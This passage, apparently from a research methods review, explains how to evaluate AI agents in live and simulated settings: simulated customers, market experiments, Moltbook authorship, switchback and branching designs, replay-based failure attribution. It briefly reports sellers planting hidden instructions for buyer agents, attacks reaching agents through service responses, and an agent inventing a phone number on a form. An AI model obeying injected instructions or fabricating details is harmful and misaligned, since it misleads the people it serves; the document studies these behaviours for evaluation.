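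Seshadri and colleagues then selected 18 tasks, three at each of six simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, and recruited people in four countries to try four tasks each. The agent's simulated success rate on these tasks averaged 50%. With American participants it succeeded 45.2% of the time, only about five points lower. The 75.9% figure isn't comparable because it covers the full set of tasks, which was easier.

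The overall difference is small because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Across the six difficulty levels, the agent's success rates in simulation and with people differed by a weighted average of 15.1 points. The simulation underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, where the rate with people was 30.8%, and overestimated it on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, where the rate with people was 39.0%.

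Part of the error at the extremes may come from how the tasks were chosen. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five simulated attempts in a row about a third of the time, and the task will then count as one with a 0% rate. A second set of simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap this explains. Task selection is a less likely explanation for the gap at 60%.

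Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated customers more directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people and ran 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people attempted each task. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. With most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, the agent appeared to do better than it did with people.

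Differences in how simulated customers and people write may explain this. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once, whereas a person might ask for help with a return and give the order number only when the agent asks for it. Agents succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people than with actual people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

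Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5-mini using what they had learned about real customers, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more humanlike, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulating the customer can also change who gets blamed for a failure. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. The margin of error on this difference is about 19 points, so it is fairly safe to say that the agent gets more blame in simulation, but not how much more. Blaming the customer is also debatable. A customer who forgets to mention her second parcel has contributed to the failure, but a good shop assistant might have asked whether she had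 another.

When comparing two agents, whether simulated customers are too easy matters less than whether they are too easy by the same amount for both agents. Each study's main comparison uses one agent, so neither study can settle this. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order, which seems the best use of a limited budget.

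The participants in both studies were also playing roles. Someone who actually wants her $80 back may be less patient than a paid volunteer, and neither study included anyone like Long, who used forged board documents. Anthropic would have learned very little about the newsroom from polite simulated users.

A simulated customer also has a scaffold, which can affect the result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models, each with four designs, through 12 published experiments on human behaviour. Agreement with the human results was limited and inconsistent, the design had a large effect, and larger models did not reliably do better. The group should therefore publish its simulated customers' instructions and keep them unchanged when it compares agents.

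### Change the market and keep the model

Simulation gives experimenters even more control over the environment. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. If a customer wants crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music, her agent searches the catalogue, questions restaurants, receives offers and pays for one.

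With each model, Bansal and colleagues changed several features of the market:

- the search, which gave either the three best matches or ordinary keyword results
- the number of results, from three to 100
- the size of the market, either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 and 300
- the sellers' honesty, since some used fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions

They measured each customer's benefit from a purchase as

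benefit = V × F − P

where V is the value of a suitable meal, P is the price, and F is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price. If a meal usually costs $11, the right one brings a benefit of $11 at that price and the wrong one a loss of $11.

Showing the agents more options made the customers worse off. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its usual setting. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

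If every customer had started with the right meal at the average price, the 65.4% fall would occur if only about a third of them, not two thirds, bought the wrong one, because each mistake turns an $11 gain into an $11 loss. The same fall would occur if about two thirds bought nothing.

The search method also affected the results. When search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With keyword search, the leading commercial models did worse, but they still beat a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores everything else.

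These results show an interaction between model and environment. In the lobby shop, recording how many wholesalers the agent's search tool returns would be useful, because the effect of a change from three to 100 could be mistaken for a change in the agent's judgement.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents into more conversations with unsuitable restaurants, whose offers may arrive first. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. An experimenter could test this explanation by holding all the offers until the last had arrived, then showing them in random order. If the losses disappeared, the cause would be the order of arrival rather than the length of the list.

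### Record what can't be frozen

The group can't hold a live shop's surroundings constant for eight weeks, but it can record them. It should save every web page, search result and price quote the agent receives, with a timestamp. It should also keep copies of each platform's rules from the first and last days, and note when the canteen closes.

With good records, the group can make a rough correction. Suppose the price of a can of cola rises from $0.50 to $0.70 in the fourth week and the shop buys another 400 cans. The increase cuts profit by $80, whoever is running the shop. The group can add the $80 back before comparing this run with an earlier one, although an agent facing the old price might have ordered more.

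Freezing goes further by giving every agent the same saved copies of the wholesalers' websites. All the agents then see the same prices, and a model tested next spring can't benefit from a better supplier that has opened since. But an agent can't order from a saved page or read one that nobody saved, and the experiment can't test whether it would notice a supplier running out of stock. The saved prices will also diverge from what the group pays. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the websites when comparing models' choices of supplier and leave them live when measuring profit.

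The group doesn't control the platform's rules, so it can only record them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that four accounts were producing 32% of all comments on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. After the platform intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. Anyone comparing the agents' behaviour before and after the intervention could have mistaken the drop for a change in the agents.

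### Who was writing on Moltbook?

Moltbook's agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Many people thought the agents had come up with this themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an agent, with no human users involved.

That assumption is unsafe. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, and the news site 404 Media, which found that people could post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that people got past the platform's checks to run spam campaigns. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful than most papers. It says that it did not verify that all accounts were non-human, even though one account in its data looks automated, having posted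 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes.

Li tried to tell the two apart by timing. Moltbook agents usually run on OpenClaw, the scaffold from CRUX #1, which wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore calculated, for each account,

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 14.5 hours has the same average gap but a CoV above 1.5. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced:

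| CoV | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The shares cover the 9,838 of 55,932 accounts that had at least five posts. Li also traced six of the most famous episodes to their first authors and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

Regular timing is good evidence of automation, since nobody posts every hour, day and night, for a week, but irregular timing is much weaker evidence of a person. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other causes of irregular timing, such as replies to mentions, posting rate limits, and a closed laptop. An agent may also wake on schedule and decide not to post.

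A long outage has the same effect. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after its security breach. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, except during the outage, would have a CoV just above 1.0 and would count as human-influenced unless Li removed the gap.

Li's main check on the method uses the same outage. Every operator had to reconnect their agent by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write or request the posts. Li also expected promotional language and owners' profiles to identify the same accounts as timing did, but neither was significantly associated with it. He takes this to mean that the three measures capture different kinds of human involvement, but it could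 equally mean that one or more of them measures it poorly.

Researchers also can't use timing to detect instructions that an owner wrote in advance. *When Agents Talk* explains that owners write files telling an agent what to believe, how to speak and which topics to discuss. If an owner writes "start a religion about lobsters" in the file and doesn't intervene again, the agent will post about lobsters every four hours and count as autonomous. Researchers would need to read the file to tell whether the religion was the agent's idea.

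In their own experiments, researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by having the scaffold log every message from a person to the agent. On someone else's platform, they need a method with a known error rate, which can't be measured from an outage. They could measure it by registering 100 agents of their own, with the platform's permission. Half would run on their schedules, and people would prompt the other half at irregular times. The researchers would then count how many agents the method classified correctly.

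The error rate could change the conclusion completely. Suppose the method gives a CoV above 1.0 to 90% of the accounts that people direct and to 40% of those they leave alone. If h is the true share of human-directed accounts, then

0.9h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.548

and h is about 0.30. With those error rates, people would be directing 30% of the accounts, and most of Moltbook's regular posters would be autonomous after all.

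## Work with a single live deployment

Registering 100 agents on a forum costs little, but most groups that put an agent in charge of a real shop have only one shop and enough money for a few runs. They therefore have to make their comparisons within a single deployment.

### The price of enough runs

The simplest way to compare two models is to repeat the whole experiment. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same model, and Δ is the true difference between the models' average profits, the number of runs each model needs is about

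n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. If profits have a standard deviation of $200 and the new model really earns $200 more on average, each model needs about 16 runs. If it earns $100 more, each needs about 63.

| True difference | Runs per model | Both models, at $1,000 a run | Both models, at $20,000 a run |
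|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 16 | $32,000 | $640,000 |
| Half a standard deviation | 63 | $126,000 | $2,520,000 |

The two prices are roughly what CRUX #1 and Anthropic's C compiler cost, according to Kapoor and colleagues. The formula assumes that runs are independent, that both models' profits are roughly normally distributed with equal variance, and that the group knows σ beforehand. All of these assumptions may fail for a shop. One huge order can determine a run's profit, and nobody knows σ before seeing several runs. If σ turns out to be $300, detecting a $200 difference takes 36 runs per model instead of 16.

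Money isn't always the main obstacle to repeating a live deployment. With a script to check Apple's review queue, 32 runs of CRUX #1 would cost about $800 in API fees, but Apple would have to review 32 nearly identical apps. Running the shop 32 times in a row, for eight weeks each, would occupy the lobby for almost five years.

With just one run of each model, the group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about four standard deviations, or $800 here. It would also need an estimate of σ from somewhere else.

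### Switch back and forth in random order

A switchback experiment divides one deployment into periods and switches the whole deployment between two conditions in random order. Ride-hailing companies test prices this way because a new price for some drivers can change how the others behave. The design suits a shop for a similar reason: all the customers deal with the same model at any one time, so the two models don't compete for the same goods, which they did in Project Deal.

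Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out how often to switch. The answer depends on the carry-over, which is how long a condition goes on affecting results after it ends. Following their design, the group would:

1. choose an outcome and a period, such as weekly profit
2. estimate the carry-over, here two weeks
3. flip a fair coin to choose the first model, then flip again once per carry-over length, except that the first and last stretches are twice as long
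4. count only the weeks in which the same model had also run the shop for the two weeks before.

For a twelve-week comparison, the flips come at the start of weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9. The coin might produce this schedule:

| Weeks | Coin | Model | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Heads | New | No, the shop has just opened |
| 3–4 | No flip | New | Yes |
| 5–6 | Tails | Old | No, the new model's effects remain |
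| 7–8 | Tails | Old | Yes |
| 9–10 | Heads | New | No, the old model's effects remain |
| 11–12 | No flip | New | Yes |

Suppose the shop makes $90 in each of the new model's counted weeks and $60 in each of the old model's. The plain difference is $30 a week. Bojinov and colleagues weight each week by the inverse of its chance of counting. Weeks 7 and 8 count only because two flips agreed, so they get twice the weight of the others, and the estimate becomes $24. The weighted estimate is correct on average over all the schedules the coin could have produced, but any one estimate can be far from the true difference.

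Twelve weeks are also too few for a convincing test. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the group recalculates it for every possible schedule and counts how many give a difference at least as large. Four flips allow 16 schedules. The mirror image of the real schedule always gives an equal difference in the opposite direction, so the p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 12.5%. With 16 weeks and six flips, it could fall to 3.1%. The original eight weeks allow only two flips, and half the time both would land on the same model.

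Even a long switchback experiment can be inconclusive. Bojinov and colleagues simulated one with 120 periods and a two-period carry-over. The true effect was 9 and the estimate was 7.25, but the p-value was 0.10. Switchbacks therefore work best for changes whose effects fade quickly. If a new wording for the agent's replies affects sales for only one day after the group withdraws it, the group can fit 54 flips into eight weeks.

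The typical mistake is to assume too short a carry-over. In another of their simulations, a true effect of 3 appeared to be about 2 when the experimenter assumed that the carry-over lasted one period instead of two. Assuming three periods gave the right answer on average but increased the variance by about half. A group that is unsure should assume a slightly longer carry-over.

### What survives the switch

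A new wording may leave few traces, but a model that runs a shop for two weeks leaves many.

| What remains | Example | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The new model reads a wrong supplier price in the old model's notes | Keep separate notes for each model |
| Stock | The old model leaves 80 sandwiches that expire the next day | Value the stock at each handover by what it could still sell for |
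| Promises | Customers use the old model's discount codes after the switch | Charge the discounts to the model that offered them |
| Reputation | Staff have heard that anyone who complains gets a refund | Discard the first weeks, if the reputation fades |
| Habits | Customers who found empty shelves now buy lunch elsewhere | Discard the first weeks, if they return |

With separate notes, a model that comes back after two weeks won't know what the shop has promised in the meantime, so it may look forgetful because of how the experiment was set up.

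Inherited work can substantially affect how well coding agents perform. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test in which agents had to fix several bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters reset the program to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on the results of earlier repairs.

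Carry-over often makes two conditions look more alike than they are, because each inherits some of the other's results. It can also make the worse condition look better. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) describes a setting where ignoring carry-over can hide much of an optimised strategy's advantage over a greedy one. In the shop, a greedy model might sell everything at a tiny margin by Friday, and a more patient model would then take over on Monday with empty shelves and have a bad week.

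The paper's remedy is a burn-in, discarding the results collected for a fixed time after each switch. It assumes that effects decay exponentially. If 37% of an effect remains after one week, 14% remains after two weeks and 5% after three, so a three-week burn-in would remove most of it. A burn-in of any length would fail to remove the effect of a reputation that doesn't fade. The benefit of a burn-in grows with the length of the experiment. Halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods in a standard switchback, but only slightly more than four times as many with a suitable burn-in.

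### Introduce the change at different sites on different dates

If the effects of a change last for months, the group can leave it in place and use several sites, as Anthropic could have done in Project Vend. It first records a few weeks of results at every site, then introduces the change at one site after another in random order. Each time, it compares the site that has just received the change with those that have not yet received it.

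Suppose the group has shops in four buildings and installs the new model in the first at the start of week 5. Over the next four weeks, that shop's average weekly profit rises from $60 to $95. The three waiting shops rise from $60 to $75, because the weather is hot and people want cold drinks. The estimated effect of the new model is

($95 − $60) − ($75 − $60) = $20 a week

This assumes that the first shop would also have gained $15 with the old model. The group can check whether the shops' results changed by similar amounts before week 5, though they might still have diverged later.

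When the second shop switches to the new model, the group should compare it only with the two shops still waiting to switch. The first shop's profit may still be rising as the new model learns its customers' tastes, which would make the second shop's gain look too small by comparison. No shop is still waiting when the last one switches, so the last shop serves only as a reference for the others.

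The calculation typically fails when a local event affects only one shop. If the canteen in the first building closes in week 6, the shop there gains customers and the others don't, and the calculation attributes the whole gain to the model. Randomizing the order in which the shops change doesn't prevent this, but it does allow a valid test of whether the result could be due to chance. Four shops can change in 24 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%. With three shops it would be 1/6, which is too large for a test at the 5% level.

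Shared memory can also spoil the comparison. If the new model writes a useful supplier's address in notes that all the agents read, the waiting shops benefit too and the difference shrinks.

If the effects fade quickly, the group can switch each site back and forth on its own schedule. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops a design of this kind that allows for carry-over. In simulations on e-commerce data, the design gave smaller standard errors than comparable designs.

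### Compare the trend before and after

With one site and a change that has to stay, the group can still compare the trend before and after the change. It fixes the date in advance, records weekly profit for as long as possible on both sides, and fits an equation such as

weekly profit = a + b × week + c × (1 after the change, 0 before) + d × (weeks since the change) + error

Here b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in slope.

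Suppose the shop makes a profit of $50 in its first week, and profit rises by $5 in each of the next five, for an average of $62.50 a week. The group then adds the bookkeeping tool, and profit averages $100 over the following six weeks, which is $37.50 more. If the old trend had continued without the tool, the second six weeks would have averaged $92.50, which leaves only $7.50 a week to attribute to the tool. That estimate assumes profit would have kept rising in a straight line, but it might have levelled off once everybody in the building knew about the shop.

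The typical failure comes from changing things after a bad week, as people tend to do. If the shop usually makes $75 and an unlucky week brings in $20, the next week will probably be better whatever the group installs. Choosing the installation date in advance prevents this mistake, but something else may still affect sales on that date. It helps to record something in the same lobby that the tool can't affect, such as sales at a coffee machine the agent doesn't run. If coffee sales also jump that week, the cause is more likely to be something in the building than the tool.

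### Save the agent and continue from the same point

Branching compares runs that start from the same moment, while the three designs above compare different weeks or different places. The group saves the agent's state on Monday of week 3, just before the agent orders the 300 sandwiches, and continues from that point once with the old model and once with the new one.

The group can copy everything in the software, including the agent's notes, message history, files and scaffold settings, but it can't copy the rest of the shop. It can't repeat a Monday with the same customers or undo an email that a wholesaler has read. If both branches email the same wholesaler, he gets two orders from one shop, and the first may affect how he responds to the second.

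Branches in a live setting therefore usually have to stop at the first contact with the outside world. This is enough to answer questions about single decisions. The group could run each model 20 times from the saved Monday and intercept each order before it is sent. If the old model orders more than 100 sandwiches in 14 of the 20 runs and the new one in only two, the new model is clearly less prone to this mistake in this situation. The test would take an afternoon, but it wouldn't show how much either model would have earned by week eight.

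To go further, the group has to replace the people with simulated ones. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes how a branch of a physical field study normally starts from a digital representation of what the researchers observed. The branch's results then depend on how closely the simulated customers' behavior matches that of the real ones. The paper also warns that a branch doesn't prove causation by itself, and that researchers still have to state their controls, repeats and possible confounders.

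A saved software state can leave out information that affects what happens after it is restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. In a version with matching random seeds, the five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. When they saved that position too, all 24 states matched the original.

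Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed this error, so the group should always include a branch in which it changes nothing and compare that branch with the original run. It should compare individual steps as well as final results, because the final results agreed in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would change a real model's behaviour. An agent that runs on a company's servers rarely repeats itself exactly anyway, so the group needs several continuations of each branch.

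### Change one step and run the rest again

Researchers also use replay to find out which step ruined a run. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where small models handled refunds, product recalls and damage reports. They selected 62 failed runs that rarely succeeded when the agent restarted from an early step. Another model read each failed run, picked one step and proposed a single replacement action.

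Canale and Soulis then restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue from there, five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted the resulting success rate. The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), although no difference between the models was statistically significant.

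As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

One failed run shows that a plausible diagnosis can be wrong. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models replaced that email, and for each replacement at least four of five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five after the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the original refund.

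A repair can work at a later step than the one that caused the failure. For example, an agent that overlooks the returns policy at step 10 may recover if someone makes it read the policy at step 40.

Changing one step also makes the model resample every later step, so the outcome can change by chance. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore estimates a distribution of outcomes for each change, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that one pair of continuations doesn't establish what an action caused. *CausalFlow* (2026) more loosely counts a step as responsible if any one of several replacements turns failure into success. If an agent recovers by luck in 20% of continuations, five replacements that have no effect would still meet this rule 67% of the time.

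Even a very small change needs an unchanged control. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) replays search agents with one of ten documents missing and attributes any difference in their behavior to the missing document. This is safe only if an agent rerun with all ten documents repeats its original run.

The group should let the agent make its later decisions afresh, because a step can matter mainly through its effect on those decisions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes a step's direct effect, which may be close to zero, from its total effect, which may be large. For example, reading the sales report earns the shop nothing directly, but it may change the next three orders.

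### What logs add without a comparison

Many published experiments have only one condition and no saved states, so readers must rely on the log. A log can rule out some explanations, such as the influence of a tool the agent never opened. It can also show that the agent raised a quote after looking up a delivery cost, but not what the agent would have quoted without looking it up.

Software can make long logs easier to read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that puts an agent's activities, its use of sub-agents and messages from people on one timeline. They tried it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The run produced 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents, and included 57 messages from the human operator.

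The timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained effort to form hypotheses. This may help explain why such papers turn out badly, but a different scaffold might have led the same model to spend more time on hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues say that separating the model's effect from the setup's requires more evidence, and that reading a few runs more carefully doesn't make them statistically sufficient.

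Counting events in logs can be misleading too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks in a safety test for agents and found that 84.9% had arrived through responses from online services. The test's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share is almost no evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to it. Similarly, if 85% of the shop's bad deals come through Slack, the group should first check what share of all the shop's deals come through Slack.

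### Can software find the decisive mistake?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can read a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from multi-agent systems. They define the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success.

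That definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, but the three experts labelled the mistakes from the logs without rerunning anything. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The accuracy figures below therefore measure agreement with the experts' judgement. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a new method.

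| Test | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best of three methods on each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | Whole log in one prompt, three newer models | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% |
| Who&When, 2026 | DeFA, same models | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 2026 | Whole log in one prompt, same models | 67.4–71.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 2026 | DeFA, same models | 75.3–85.4% | 76.3–80.3% |

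The two 2025 figures come from different methods. Giving the model the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, while showing it one step at a time worked best for identifying the step. The two papers also average their results differently, so small differences between the years mean little.

The rise to about 50% of steps seems to come mainly from DeFA's method, because the newer models still find fewer than a fifth of the steps when they simply read the log. DeFA first has the model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their consequences before choosing one.

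The higher scores on Who&When Pro are less relevant to a live shop. Who&When Pro inserts its mistakes deliberately, so the location of each one is known, but inserted mistakes may stand out more than natural ones. Simple prompts find about 70% of the faulty steps there, compared with less than 20% in the original collection, though imprecise labels in the original may account for some of the gap.

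Long logs are another problem. In the 2025 test, accuracy at identifying the decisive step fell to nearly zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. DeFA divides long logs into segments, which should help, but an eight-week shop would produce many thousands of steps. There may also be no single decisive step if the shop lost money because the agent gave away a little too much in each of 200 conversations.

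The model that agrees most often with others about which step to blame for a failure may not be the best at finding a step that can be repaired. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, the highest share of any model, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs. When GPT-6 Luna read the same failures twice, it picked the same step only 74% of the time.

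The most sensible use of these tools is to list suspicious steps for testing. The group could ask for the ten most suspicious in the shop's log, then test each one by branching, as far as the saved states allow.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent is much quicker. Suppose the group asks why it ordered 300 sandwiches, and it replies that a conference was coming to the building. The model writes that reply after reading the log, and nothing guarantees that the reply reflects the calculations that led to the order. Another model that had never placed the order could read the same log and give the same explanation.

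A reason the agent wrote down before it placed the order is somewhat better evidence, since the model had that text in its context when it acted. It may still be incomplete. The agent may have mentioned the conference but placed the order mainly because of an instruction to keep the shelves full.

The group can test the explanation by restoring the state before the order and running the agent from there 20 times with the message about the conference and 20 times with it deleted. If the agent orders about 300 sandwiches in 15 runs with the message and 14 without it, the conference probably wasn't the main cause. If the numbers are 15 and 2, the explanation was largely right.

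The same test would work for the invented phone number in CRUX #1. The experimenters could delete the warning about unnecessary requests for help from the agent's instructions, resume the run just before the agent reaches Apple's form, and stop each branch before the agent submits anything.
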